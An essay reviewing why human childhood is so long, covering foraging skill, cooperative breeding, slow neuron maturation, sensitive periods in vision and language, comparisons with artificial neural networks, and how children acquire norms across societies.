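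Plentiful food lets children grow up sooner, but they still take more than a decade, so food can't be all that holds them back. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* gives an average age at first menstruation of 16.6 years among the !Kung, who until recently lived as foragers in the Kalahari, whereas well-fed girls in rich countries reach it at 12 or 13. The brain's high energy needs may well have led selection to favour a small body in early childhood, but they don't hold back a well-fed child's growth now.

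### Skills that pay off late

Feeding a small child for longer saves nothing overall unless the extra years bring some benefit. In the best-known proposal, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues argued in 2000 that people need the time to learn to get food. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) describes their model, in which humans came to live on foods that are rich in energy but hard to obtain, such as game. Young foragers eat more than they produce for up to 20 years. Men's production then keeps rising until they are about 35 to 40, reaching well above what they eat, and the surplus feeds the next generation while they learn. Women of childbearing age produce about as much as they use, and older women somewhat more.

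Delaying breeding to spend another year learning helps an animal only if it survives to use what it learned. If one in ten animals dies each year, the delay has to raise later reproductive output by 11% to offset the risk of dying. If one in a hundred dies, 1% is enough. Among human foragers, death rates fall steeply during childhood and then stay roughly level until about 40, so waiting is fairly safe. But low mortality only makes delay less risky, and women lose more from having fewer fertile years than from the risk of dying. Hunter-gatherer women typically have their first child at about 20 and their last at about 38. If the age at last birth stays the same, each year's delay in the first birth shortens that period by more than 5%.

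Most tests of the skill explanation have gone against it. A 2002 study by Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe compared Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who had spent years at boarding school, and so had missed much of the practice, with those who had stayed in the bush. The two groups were about equally good at digging up tubers and hitting archery targets. Hitting a target is much easier than finding and following an animal, so this result is better evidence about gathering than about hunting. Hadza children can also largely feed themselves. When researchers followed them on foraging trips and counted what they ate on the way, the children often collected more calories in a day than an adult needs.

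San children in southern Africa begin foraging much later than Hadza children. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Kristen Hawkes, Blurton Jones and others attributed this difference to scarce water, predators, the risk of getting lost and the food available nearby. If they are right, the age at which children start to contribute depends a good deal on the local landscape. Pretelli and colleagues also compared children's foraging across 28 societies. Hagen reports that children matched young adults at collecting fruit and shellfish by adolescence, but lagged for longer with tubers and game.

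Hunting is the best case for Kaplan's model, because it takes longest to learn. Jeremy Koster and colleagues collected about 23,000 records from more than 1,800 people, mostly men, at 40 locations. Skill rose faster than in Kaplan's curves, peaked in the early thirties and then declined little for years. Only 7% of the records came from people under 20 and 0.2% from children under 10, so they show little about how children learn to hunt. But hunters continued to improve for more than a decade after they had stopped growing. People can evidently learn to hunt in an adult body, and a stronger body would make some of the practice easier, so the decades it takes to master hunting don't explain why the learner should stay small.

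Knowing more may not even bring in more food. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* found that returns rise differently with age for foods that are harder to get, but that people with more ecological knowledge did not get better returns. Much of this evidence is compatible with Kaplan's model as an explanation of why people live so long after they grow up, since the late surplus is real even if it is flatter than first thought. But the model is now a weak explanation of slow growth, at least if the skills in question are those of getting food.

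### Who feeds the children

A slow-growing species risks dying out. Primates with bigger brains tend to have their first young later and wait longer between births, and their longer lives only partly make up for this. Burkart and colleagues describe an estimate of the brain size at which a primate species whose mothers raise their young alone could no longer replace its numbers. This "gray ceiling" is about 665 cubic centimetres. Female great apes are below it, with brains of 326 to 434 cubic centimetres, but the average woman's brain is well above it, at 1,213.

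Humans got past the ceiling by having babies closer together. Hunter-gatherer mothers give birth about every three years, which is possible because other people help to feed and carry their children, an arrangement biologists call cooperative breeding. A woman who had a child every three years from the age of 20 to 38 would have seven. If none died and each depended on the family until 20, the family would be supporting all seven when the last was born. In reality about half might survive, which still leaves three or four to feed at once. Slow growth reduces how much food each child needs per day, though the child must be fed for more years.

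Hagen simulated such families using data on what foragers of each age eat and produce. Middle-aged parents ran a large energy deficit. Families could cover it if older children found more of their own food, the mother stopped having babies in midlife and older parents passed on their surplus. This fits the grandmother hypothesis, in which women evolved to stop reproducing and help their daughters' children instead. It also fits Kaplan's version, which includes grandfathers. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, Kaplan and colleagues found that grandfathers gave grandchildren more calories than grandmothers did.

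Hawkes and colleagues have used grandmothers to explain the long childhood. In their account, selection lengthened adult life because older women could help, and later maturity followed, as it generally does in mammals that live longer. Childhood would then need no separate purpose, such as learning to hunt. However, a long life only makes it possible for mammals to mature late. They must still gain something from the delay. In most versions of the theory behind this pattern, they gain a larger adult body, but human children are slow to grow one.

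Help from others is therefore better evidence for how a long human childhood became possible than for why it evolved. Marmosets, which are small monkeys, also breed cooperatively, and Burkart and colleagues point out that marmoset brains, like ours, continue to develop into adulthood. Yet a marmoset is fully grown in about two years. Cooperative breeding allowed our ancestors to grow more slowly, but something else caused them to do so.

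### The clock inside human neurons

Human neurons mature slowly even in an animal that matures fast. When researchers transplant neurons grown from human stem cells into a mouse's cortex, the cells take about nine months to develop adult-like shapes and connections, while transplanted mouse neurons take four weeks. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2024) cites this as evidence of a clock inside the cell. *Old enough to be a model?*, a 2026 review, reports that neurons grown from chimpanzee and bonobo cells also mature faster than human ones. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that transplanted human neurons extend their branches more slowly than chimpanzee neurons at first but end up with more complex ones.

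Human development is slow, especially in neurons. Early human embryos develop two to three times more slowly than mouse embryos, but human neurons take about ten times as long to mature as mouse neurons, so their extra delay needs a separate explanation.

Human neurons develop slowly partly because of their mitochondria, the structures in a cell that use oxygen to release energy from food. Iwata, Casimir and colleagues (2023), in *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development*, found that mitochondria take three to four weeks to mature in mouse neurons and several months in human ones. Two weeks into development, mouse neurons could use oxygen at more than ten times the rate of human neurons. Human neurons also turned more of their fuel into lactate instead of using it in the mitochondria. Blocking the enzyme responsible and supplying fatty acids as extra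 fuel made human neurons mature sooner. At 24 days old, the treated neurons had the shape of untreated ones at 58 days, and they were more excitable and had more synapses. Slowing the mitochondria of mouse neurons slowed their growth. But no treatment made human neurons develop as fast as mouse neurons, so mitochondria can't be the only cause.

Ciceri and colleagues found another brake on maturation, which cells acquire before they become neurons. Chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA keep the genes for mature functions silent but ready to switch on. Neurons inherit these marks and lose them gradually. The researchers treated the dividing parent cells for eight days with a drug against EZH2, an enzyme that adds such marks, then washed it out before triggering the formation of neurons. On day 35, the resulting neurons had the level of gene activity that untreated ones reach on day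 50. Mouse neurons contain fewer of the molecules needed to make EZH2, and the same treatment had only a mild effect on them. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* reports that a mixture of drugs that partly targets such marks also speeds up the maturation of human neurons.

Researchers can change this pace with eight days of drug treatment, so it is not a physical limit, and there are signs that selection has acted on it. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (Libé-Philippot, 2025) reviews work on SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C, two genes that arose by duplication early in the history of our genus and that no other living species has. They slow the maturing of synapses. When researchers reduced their activity in human neurons transplanted into mice, the neurons had as many synapses after 18 months as those of a child of five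 to ten. Selection also appears to remove broken copies of SRGAP2C, so working copies seem to matter. Mice given the gene form more connections and learn better, but the better learning could come from the extra connections rather than from slower maturation.

It is harder to say whether faster neuron development causes problems. People with only one working copy of the gene SYNGAP1 often have intellectual disability and epilepsy, and human neurons that lack it form synapses early and have disrupted plasticity, according to *Syngap1 regulates the synaptic drive and membrane excitability of Parvalbumin-positive interneurons*. But synapses need this gene for learning at any age, and it also affects how the brain produces neurons, so the early synapse formation may be one of several symptoms rather than the cause of these conditions.

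The same problem affects a newer experiment. Soutschek, Lo Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *A human-specific microRNA controls the timing of excitatory synaptogenesis*, blocked a small regulatory molecule that is active in human neurons but that chimpanzees probably cannot make. Synapses became denser early on, and the neurons' branches were later less complex. The simpler branches look like a harmful effect of maturing too fast. Yet the treatment also made the mitochondria less active, which should have slowed the neurons' maturation, given Iwata and colleagues' results. Either the molecule and the mitochondria affect the pace of maturation quite separately, or the treated cells were unhealthy.

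These findings count against the idea that the slow pace is left over from a tight birth. The brakes identified so far mainly delay the growth of branches and synapses, and much of the delay falls after birth. Slowing synapse formation in a five-year-old would do little to make the head smaller at birth. The clocks in cortical neurons cannot explain why the rest of the body takes so long, since nobody has shown that they control the growth of the skeleton or the onset of puberty. Libé-Philippot suggests that several brakes together keep the slow pace stable while still allowing small variations between brain regions. This suggestion is speculative, but it is hard to see why so many brakes would have accumulated if the pace made no difference.

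### Late pruning and myelination

The human brain takes five to ten years to form its synapses, by Libé-Philippot's figures, compared with months in macaques and weeks in mice. After the number of synapses peaks in childhood, the brain gradually removes many of them, partly according to which ones experience has used, and its energy needs fall as it does so. In the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and self-control, Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues reported in 2011 that this pruning continues into the third decade of life. *The Synaptic Clock*, a 2026 review, describes a related molecular change that is also slow in humans. SYNGAP1 shifts towards its mature form over two to four weeks in rodents, but continues to do so until the age of 10 to 15 in humans. The review considers this both a benefit and a risk, because a longer period of plasticity also gives development more time to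 go wrong.

Pruning that depends on experience can't finish before the experience happens, so some delay is unavoidable, but that doesn't explain a delay of twenty years. Biologists know even less about why myelin takes so long. Kliesch suggests that slow signals make an infant's brain build up its picture of the world from simple parts, and give early experience more influence over that picture. The timing alone doesn't show whether slow myelination was favoured by selection for this benefit or is only a consequence of having a great many fibres to cover.

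However, late brain wiring doesn't explain why adulthood comes so late. Many cortical regions are still maturing in people's thirties, but the average !Kung woman had her first child at 19. Dependence doesn't end when the body stops growing, either. !Kung women in their mid-twenties, who typically had two or more children, still got food from their families.

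## What a long immature period does for learning

Human neurons mature slowly, and the brain keeps pruning its connections into a person's twenties. If this slowness has a use, the obvious candidate is learning, because a brain that is still developing its connections can adapt them to its environment.

"Children need time to learn" can mean several things. Children may need a certain amount of experience, such as a number of words heard. They may need it in a certain order, or at a certain stage of the brain's development. Or they may need the calendar time itself, because a brain can only change so fast. A child could meet one of these needs without meeting the others. Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby hears about a million words a month, which would add up to 216 million by the age of eighteen. At 150 words a minute, that is 24,000 hours, or less than three years of continuous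 speech. So the amount of language a child hears doesn't by itself explain why growing up takes so long.

### Four proposals

Portmann called the first year after birth the "extrauterine spring". Other precocial mammals spend the equivalent stage in the womb, where little changes from day to day, but a human child spends it among people while learning to stand, speak and act with a purpose. Gómez-Robles and colleagues describe the modern form of the argument, which is that surroundings can shape the brain's circuits more when more of the brain's development happens after birth. If so, a baby born early should be ahead of a baby conceived on the same day but still in the womb in whatever depends on experience.

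Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, focus more on the parents' intelligence than on the child's. They argue that helpless infants are hard to keep alive, so evolution favours intelligent parents. Intelligent parents have big brains, and so will their children, who must therefore be born earlier to fit safely through the birth canal. Being born earlier makes infants more helpless, which favours even more intelligent parents.

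The model multiplies two probabilities. The chance of surviving birth falls as the newborn's head approaches and passes a fixed radius of 5.48 cm. The chance of then surviving to maturity is

P = e^(−0.4 × M / I)

where M is the number of months from birth to maturity and I is the parent's intelligence, so doubling the parent's intelligence halves the death rate. If intelligence equals the adult head radius in centimetres, as Piantadosi and Kidd assume when they map survival, their equations give these best times for birth:

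| Adult head radius | Best time of birth (months after conception) | Chance of reaching maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 19.6 (already mature) | 79% |
| 6.0 cm | 9.5 | 47% |
| 8.4 cm (human) | 8.0 | 55% |
| 10.0 cm | 7.5 | 60% |

Above about 6 cm, a bigger brain combined with an earlier birth does better, so the trend can reinforce itself. But a small-brained species whose young are born mature does best of all. Something else would have to move a species through the less successful combinations in between, and Piantadosi and Kidd suggest that one of the older explanations of human evolution might account for this.

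The model can't explain a long childhood, though. In it, an animal is mature once its head reaches 99% of adult size. Piantadosi and Kidd fitted the growth curve to babies in their first 13 weeks, and that curve puts maturity at 19.6 months after conception for every species. Childhood in the model therefore lasts about a year. The model also assumes that either the pelvis or the mother's energy supply limits the newborn's head size, so it complements those explanations.

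Piantadosi and Kidd tested the idea on 23 groups of non-human primates. Those that wean their young later did better on tests of intelligence, with a rank correlation of 0.62, and the correlation held when they controlled for brain size. But weaning age is a doubtful measure of helplessness. Human mothers wean earlier than chimpanzee mothers do, so by this measure human infants are less helpless than chimpanzee infants. Late weaning also gives a young animal longer to learn under its mother's protection, which would produce the same correlation for a different reason.

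The psychologist Alison Gopnik gives a similar reason in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020). Every learner has to choose between using what it knows and exploring, as when you choose between a restaurant you like and a new one that may be worse but will teach you something. Exploring is most useful at the start, when you know little and have a long time to use what you find. It also helps a learner avoid settling on the first decent answer when a much better one is very different. But exploring takes time and energy, and an animal that has to feed itself has little of either to spare. On this view, children can explore because someone else provides for them. Gopnik predicts that children should sometimes learn better than adults, when the truth is unusual and finding it means trying things that look unpromising.

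Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, tested this with 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults. Players saw 16 blocks, each with black or white stripes or spots, and chose whether to put each one on a machine. Most blocks won a sticker or a star, but one combination, say white stripes, lost two. Players who set a block aside lost nothing but didn't find out what it would have done. Someone who loses two stars on a white striped block may well conclude that all white blocks are bad, avoid them, and never find out that the white spotted ones were fine.

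Most adults fell into this trap. Children were more likely to work out the true rule, and the odds for four- and five-year-olds were about ten times those for adults. Early in the game, both groups made similar predictions about what an untried block would do. But when they expected a loss from putting a block on the machine, the youngest children still did so about 76% of the time, compared with 6% for adults. In a further experiment, adults and children who were shown the kind of evidence the other group collects learned as that group does.

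The youngest children also won the least, 8.75 stickers on average against 11.16 stars for adults. Gopnik expects this, since exploration is supposed to reduce rewards now and increase them later. But it means that children beat adults only in what they learned. The children also had the blocks they had tried laid out as a reminder, and they did not do clearly better than adults when the blocks came in a new colour. The adults were online workers whose bonus depended on their stars, so they had a reason to avoid risk. In another experiment, adults told to learn as much as possible explored much as children did. Exploring widely may therefore be something adults can do but usually don't, rather than an ability the brain loses.

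Which age explores more, though, seems to depend on whether one counts risks taken or variety. In a search game that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Children's Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI*, children tried more new squares than adults but scored lower. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* reports that older children switch more between the things a new toy can do, while younger children are more likely to get stuck on one. Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) accept that children generally explore more than adults but consider the cause of the change unsettled.

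The exploratory advantage also covers only part of childhood. In one of the experiments that Gopnik reviews, four-year-olds could see that a person's behaviour came from the situation, but six-year-olds attributed it to personality regardless of the evidence, as adults tend to. Teenagers were flexible again when reasoning about people, but not about machines. So from about six to eleven, children grow slowly and depend on others without much of an exploratory advantage.

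The newest proposal, from Cusack and colleagues, mainly concerns the first year. They compare infants to foundation models, the large artificial neural networks that learn general patterns from a mass of unlabelled data before anyone trains them for a particular task. A young baby knows too few words to learn from labels and can do too little to learn much from the results of its actions. But it can see, hear and feel, and it can learn to predict what comes next. On this account, it builds a general picture of the world before attaching words and actions to it, and so learns both faster.

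Unlike Gopnik's account, this one predicts that the way children learn changes at about the end of the first year. The parts of the brain that sort things into categories or choose actions should become involved in learning only then. Cusack and colleagues also expect infants to learn about the non-social world at least as fast as about people. Researchers could test both predictions with brain scans.

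The proposal needs to explain why the baby has to be helpless while it learns. A foal sees and hears as much as a baby does, and can also walk over to look at things. Being unable to act is a benefit only if acting too soon interferes with learning. Cusack and colleagues support this idea with simulated bodies. A network that has learned one movement through reward generally has to start again for the next, whereas one that has first watched without acting can adapt to many. This shows that watching first can help, but not that helplessness is necessary, since a foal could watch first too. Cusack and colleagues also leave open how far babies are helpless simply because walking on two legs is hard.

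### How a sensitive period opens and closes

All of these proposals assume that a young brain learns some things more readily than an old one. The best-understood example is the sensitive period in which the visual cortex divides its cells between the two eyes. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye in young kittens. Most cells in the visual cortex stopped responding to that eye, and when the researchers reopened it, the kittens saw poorly through it even though the eye was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye had almost no effect. In kittens, signals from the two eyes compete for the same cells, so the open eye takes over cells that would otherwise have responded to the closed one.

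The sensitive period starts some time after the eyes open, when certain inhibitory neurons in the cortex mature and begin to damp down stray activity, so that signals driven by the outside world stand out. Takao Hensch and colleagues studied mice that release too little GABA, the chemical these neurons use. Closing an eye had little effect on these mice at any age until the researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's action. The sensitive period then began, even in adults. Mice raised in the dark also reach it late. Its start therefore depends on the state of the circuit, which depends partly on experience, and age is only a rough guide to that state.

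Later, a mesh of proteins and sugars hardens around the inhibitory neurons, and molecules in myelin inhibit nerve fibres from sprouting. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats, and closing one eye again changed which eye the cells responded to. The adult brain had kept at least some of its plasticity, which the mesh had been suppressing. This makes sense if further change would do more harm than good to a circuit that already suits the animal.

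The formula that dates events in mammalian brain development puts the start of this period at about eleven weeks after birth in humans and four weeks in chimpanzees, though either figure could be wrong by several weeks. The period now starts after birth, which gives Portmann some support. But Gómez-Robles and colleagues conclude that the special features of human plasticity have more to do with later stages of development than with the first months.

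### When sight comes early or late

Preterm babies provide a natural test of Portmann's prediction, because they start to see while others of the same age since conception are still in the womb. Jandó, Mikó-Baráth and colleagues (2012), in *Early-onset binocularity in preterm infants reveals experience-dependent visual development in humans*, showed babies random-dot patterns that produce a particular electrical response only in a brain that combines the signals from both eyes. The response depended on how long a baby had been seeing, not on its physical maturity, so preterm babies developed it at an earlier age since conception. The visual cortex can evidently use experience well before the normal date of birth.

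Other parts of vision don't behave like this. Horwood, Toor and Riddell (2015), in *Convergence and Accommodation Development Is Preprogrammed in Premature Infants*, followed 32 preterm and 45 full-term babies for six months and found that turning the eyes inward and focusing on near objects developed on a built-in schedule, regardless of the preterm babies' extra experience. *The visual function assessment* found the same division within a single group of babies. At 35 weeks after conception, preterm babies already followed a moving object better than full-term newborns did, but they couldn't tell stripes apart or notice a coloured target until about their due date. Results for sharpness of vision conflict. *Visual Maturation at Term Equivalent Age in Very Premature Infants* reports that very premature babies saw more sharply at their due date than newborns do, yet the time since birth made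 no difference.

So an earlier start brings forward some abilities and not others. The binocular vision result shows that experience matters, but not that it has to come at a particular age. The focusing results are better evidence that calendar time matters, because some tissue has to mature first and extra visual experience doesn't speed that up. An early start also doesn't put preterm babies ahead overall. In *The visual function assessment*, many of them failed or refused tests of visual attention during their first year. Illness and the strain of early birth may explain this, so it is only weak evidence against Portmann.

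Animal experiments show more directly that experience can come too soon. Kliesch cites work in which researchers let light into the eggs of bobwhite quails. The chicks' vision developed faster but their hearing suffered, and at hatching they showed no preference for their mother's call. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* describes a similar experiment on ferrets, whose eyelids are closed at birth. Letting them see patterns too early altered how excitable the circuits in their visual cortex were and how the cells responded to changes over time, though their tuning to fine detail hardly changed. Closed eyelids may prevent vision until a first version of the circuit is ready for it. These experiments concern the order of development, since the quails saw no less than usual but began seeing before their hearing had had time to develop.

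Gaining sight late leaves lasting deficits, but people recover more than the kittens might suggest. Kliesch reports that children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens, have trouble processing faces later in life if doctors don't treat them within four months. By then they have had years of practice with faces, so a lack of experience is unlikely to be the whole reason. This is good evidence for an early sensitive period. In India, Pawan Sinha and colleagues have studied children and teenagers who gained their sight after many years of blindness from birth. Their vision stays blurred, but many learn within months to tell faces from other things, and some can soon recognise by eye a shape they have only felt. These skills required visual experience, but apparently not early in life.

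### When language comes late

Nearly everyone hears or sees a language from birth, so the best evidence about learning a first language late comes from deaf people. Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and some meet their first usable language only at school or later. In 1990 Elissa Newport compared deaf American adults who had started signing at different ages. All of them handled basic word order, but those who had started at birth had the best command of the complicated verb forms of American Sign Language, those who had started at four to six did less well, and those who had started after twelve did worst. They had all signed daily for decades, so the difference is hard to attribute to practice.

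In 2002, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues published a comparison of two groups of deaf adults who had begun to sign at similar ages, late in childhood. One group had been born deaf and had had little language before that. The other group had learned to speak before losing their hearing, and they signed much better. Age alone therefore doesn't explain why some people who start late sign badly. An early language, even a spoken one, prepares the brain for a later language of a different kind. This is the closest thing in human evidence to the general foundation that Cusack and colleagues describe. However, children without a language also miss much of what other people would have told them, which could hold back more than grammar.

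Learning a second language late is a much milder case. Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues estimated in 2018, using an online English quiz taken by some 670,000 people, that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about 17 and then falls. A later reanalysis found a sharp fall only in some groups of learners. Adults who move abroad also tend to have jobs and keep using their first language, so they usually get less practice in the new one than children do. This makes the effects of age, amount of practice and the first language hard to separate, so the late first-language learners are better evidence that timing matters.

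### Artificial networks that start badly, or start small

Researchers can change the order of an artificial neural network's experience while keeping the amount the same, which nobody could do with a child. In 2019 Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained a network to recognise pictures, which they blurred for the first part of the training. If the blur went on for too long, the network never reached normal accuracy, however long it trained on sharp pictures afterwards. Turning the pictures upside down at the start did no lasting harm. Later work found a similar effect in extremely simple networks. Early training can therefore create a sensitive period without any of the brain's chemical brakes, by committing a network to one kind of solution that later training only refines.

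Starting with blurred vision can also help. A newborn's eyesight is poor, and Cusack and colleagues mention the proposal that this pushes it towards the large-scale features that matter for recognising faces. Children treated late for cataracts miss this stage, since their eyesight is already sharper than a newborn's when they begin to see. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues found that neural networks trained on blurred faces before sharp ones could recognise faces over a wider range of blur than networks trained in the reverse order. In 2025 Zejin Lu and colleagues increased sharpness, contrast and colour during training, roughly as they improve for a growing child, and the resulting networks relied more on shape and less on surface texture, as people do. These results don't contradict those of Achille and colleagues, who tested their networks only on sharp pictures and found the harm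 only when the blur lasted long.

The results for language are less encouraging. In the 1990s Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network learned grammar only if it started with simple sentences or a short memory, but others soon found that networks could do as well or better without such help. Since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM competition have trained language models on no more than 100 million words, about what a child has heard by its early teens. Many entrants in the first round sorted the text from easy to hard, but most gained little. Changing the model's design helped much more. In 2024 Steven Feng and colleagues trained models on recorded speech to children, ordered by the children's ages, and found that the order made almost no difference.

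Limits on the learner may help learning more than the order of the lessons does. Masato Mita and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small language model whose memory span grew during training learned grammar better than models with a full span or a fixed short one. This fits the old idea that children learn language well because they can hold only a little of it in mind at once. But the result comes from one kind of small model, and the strongest language models learn grammar very well without such a limit.

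Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models don't learn a second language worse when they start it later. The models also forgot their first language when training on it stopped, which people who have grown up with a language rarely do to the same degree. The models behaved more like people only when the researchers made their connections harder to change partway through training. This suggests that the human pattern comes from a loss of plasticity, and that learning one language doesn't by itself interfere with learning another.

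All this is weak evidence about children. Achille's blurred pictures had a lasting effect on a network, but Constantinescu's late second language did not, so one can find a network to support either view of sensitive periods. Cusack and colleagues call their own comparison abstract and say that current models are not biologically plausible. They also estimate that infants need tens of thousands of times less data and energy than large networks do, so the two are very unlikely to learn in the same way. A network has no growing body and no caregivers who adjust to what it can do. Most importantly here, its age is a count of training steps, and the same training can take a week on slow computers or a day on fast ones without changing the result. Networks can therefore provide some evidence about the amount and order of training, but they can't show whether a brain needs eighteen years.

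### Did learning lengthen childhood?

Even if immaturity helps children learn, that may not be why selection lengthened childhood. Gopnik concedes that the link between long childhoods and clever adults could be a by-product. Selection may have favoured a longer life, with a longer period of growth and a bigger brain as consequences, or a bigger brain may take longer to build. In either case, children would still use the extra years to learn.

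If immaturity at birth generally served learning, one would expect to see it in other animals, but the link seems to hold in some birds and not in mammals. Crows and parrots hatch helpless, depend on their parents for a long time and are unusually intelligent. Piantadosi and Kidd cite them as evidence for a link between helpless young and clever adults, although their own feedback loop can't apply to animals that lay eggs. For mammals, Gómez-Robles and colleagues report that the available evidence shows no relationship between how altricial a species is and its adaptations for social behaviour. Mice and rats are born far less developed than elephants or dolphins, and nobody thinks this has made them better learners. This objection is strong against Portmann's argument about birth but weaker against Gopnik's, which concerns how long the young take to grow up, because elephants and dolphins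 do take many years.

Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that macaques are a more awkward case for them. A macaque's visual system seems to represent objects in much the same way as ours, yet its infancy is much shorter. So a primate brain can apparently build a good general picture of the visible world without a year of helplessness. Cusack and colleagues reply that human vision may have extra features that support specifically human skills, and they call for research to find them. Until someone does, the macaque evidence suggests that human vision takes so long to develop because human tissue matures slowly, not because the learning requires that much time.

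The best evidence that selection can trade fast development for learning comes from comparisons within a species, where individuals share a brain plan and way of life. Gopnik cites a study of cabbage white butterflies in which individuals that relied more on learning took longer to develop and had fewer young, as the theory predicts. No comparable evidence exists for humans. Such evidence would have to show that children who mature more slowly, for reasons unrelated to food or illness, eventually learn more, and that this benefit once outweighed the lost years of reproduction.

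## How children acquire values from the people around them

Most research on sensitive periods concerns vision and language, but a long childhood may matter more for values. Vision develops in much the same way in children everywhere, while ideas about sharing, marriage and respect for elders vary from place to place, and children can only learn the local ideas from people who already hold them.

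Here, having a value means caring about something for its own sake, enough to give something up for it when nobody is watching and no reward will follow. Many values are also norms, which are rules about what people ought to do. Someone who holds a norm tends to object when others break it, and may accept a loss to punish them.

Children can know a rule for years before they follow it. In 2013 Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris reported that American three-year-olds say they should share stickers equally but correctly predict that they will keep most of them. Children did not share equally until they were seven or eight.

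A person can also follow a rule without caring about it. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) defines a social norm as a rule people follow because they believe enough others follow it and expect them to. A personal norm is someone's own belief about what is right. It is closer to a value because the person could keep it after moving to a place where nobody shared it.

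### From attachment to punishment

By the end of their first year, babies are attached to their caregivers. They go to them when frightened and explore more confidently with them nearby. A caregiver may be the first thing a child cares about besides itself, though attachment isn't itself a value. Attachment also seems to make children more willing to accept rules. In studies that began in the 1990s, Grazyna Kochanska found that toddlers with a warm, responsive relationship with their mothers obeyed them more willingly, and were later less likely to cheat or touch forbidden toys when left alone. Parents and children share genes, though, so inherited agreeableness could explain both the warm relationship and the child's obedience.

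Young children prefer to copy people who have been right before and who speak with a familiar accent. They also notice whom others respect. Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one whom bystanders watched for ten seconds and one whom they ignored. The odds that a child would copy the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one.

Once children have chosen someone to copy, they copy a great deal, including steps that do nothing. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The first few pokes were useless. When the box was transparent, so that this was visible, the chimpanzees left those pokes out, but most of the children copied them. Other researchers have found that children copy useless steps even after an adult tells them to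 avoid anything silly. This wastes time if the reward is the only goal, but many customs have no visible purpose, and a child who dropped every step that seemed pointless would never learn them. The habit may not be universal in early childhood. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett reported in 2015 that Aka children, from a foraging people in central Africa, copied few useless steps, although Aka adults did copy them.

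After seeing someone do something, children also quickly conclude that everyone ought to do it that way. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) let three-year-olds see an adult do something arbitrary with a few objects, just once and without any hint that it was the proper way. When a puppet then did something else with the objects, many children protested. Because children infer rules from a single action, they sometimes invent rules that nobody holds, but they can also pick up norms that adults never state.

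In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues studied whether 603 children aged four to 14, from six societies, would punish selfishness towards somebody else. The children began to do so in middle childhood, roughly between six and 12, and the change with age was similar in all six societies. So children protest when a puppet breaks a rule, which requires no sacrifice, several years before they begin to punish selfishness on someone else's behalf.

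### Does helplessness make infants social?

Human infants may learn from others so readily because they can do so little for themselves. Kliesch calls this the postnatal dependency hypothesis. An infant's senses and curiosity develop well before its motor skills. At two months it will learn to kick to move a mobile above its crib, but it can't handle objects until three or four months, or fetch them until much later. In the meantime, it gets most of what it wants through adults. When it reaches for a toy and fails, someone hands the toy over, and in time the failed reach turns into pointing.

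To get things done in this way, the infant has to notice where adults are looking, what their voices signal and what they have seen. By the time it can walk, it has had about a year of practice acting through other people, and it keeps doing so. A young chimpanzee has less need to act through others, because it rides on its mother, sees roughly what she sees and can soon pick things up for itself. On this account, humans need no special instinct for social learning, because ordinary learning in an unusual situation would produce the same result.

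Kliesch cites some supporting evidence. Infants who can reach for things pay less attention to social signals than those who can't. When eight-month-olds see one thing with a partner and something conflicting alone, they tend to remember what they saw with the partner, and this bias is gone by 12 months. But an infant's memory, attention and muscles all change over those months, so the bias could fade for reasons unrelated to movement. Kliesch also mentions that Japanese macaques learned to use a rake while confined to a chair, which shows that restraint can focus an animal on a task but not that it makes the animal learn from others.

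Burkart and colleagues object that taking another's perspective isn't specific to helpless infants. It lasts into human adulthood. One form of it, keeping track of a partner's task as well as one's own, also occurs in several other primates and in rats. Among these species, this form is unrelated to how helpless the young are at birth. This is good evidence against the idea that human helplessness created the ability, but Kliesch could still be right that helplessness strengthens it.

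The best test would be to study children who stay unable to move for longer than usual. In 2002 Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported that young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles but doesn't impair the mind, were ahead of other children in some aspects of grammar. The hypothesis would predict this, but the study was small, and parents may well talk more to a child who can't move away.

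Even if Kliesch is right, helplessness explains only why children attend to other people. Kliesch acknowledges that the hypothesis makes few predictions about what children learn from them. An infant that looks to adults for guidance could learn cruelty as easily as kindness. The helplessness also mostly ends when children walk and talk, long before their behaviour reflects most of the norms that vary between societies.

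### Fairness in different societies

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged four to 15. The two children sat facing each other while an experimenter set out treats for both. One child could accept the division or reject it, and if that child rejected it, neither got anything. Some pairs saw divisions that gave the deciding child one treat and the other child four, and other pairs saw the reverse. Every pair also saw equal divisions for comparison.

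In all seven societies, children came to reject getting less than the other child. They did so by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada, but not until about ten in a Maya village in Mexico. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did children also come to reject getting more than the other child, and they began to do so years later.

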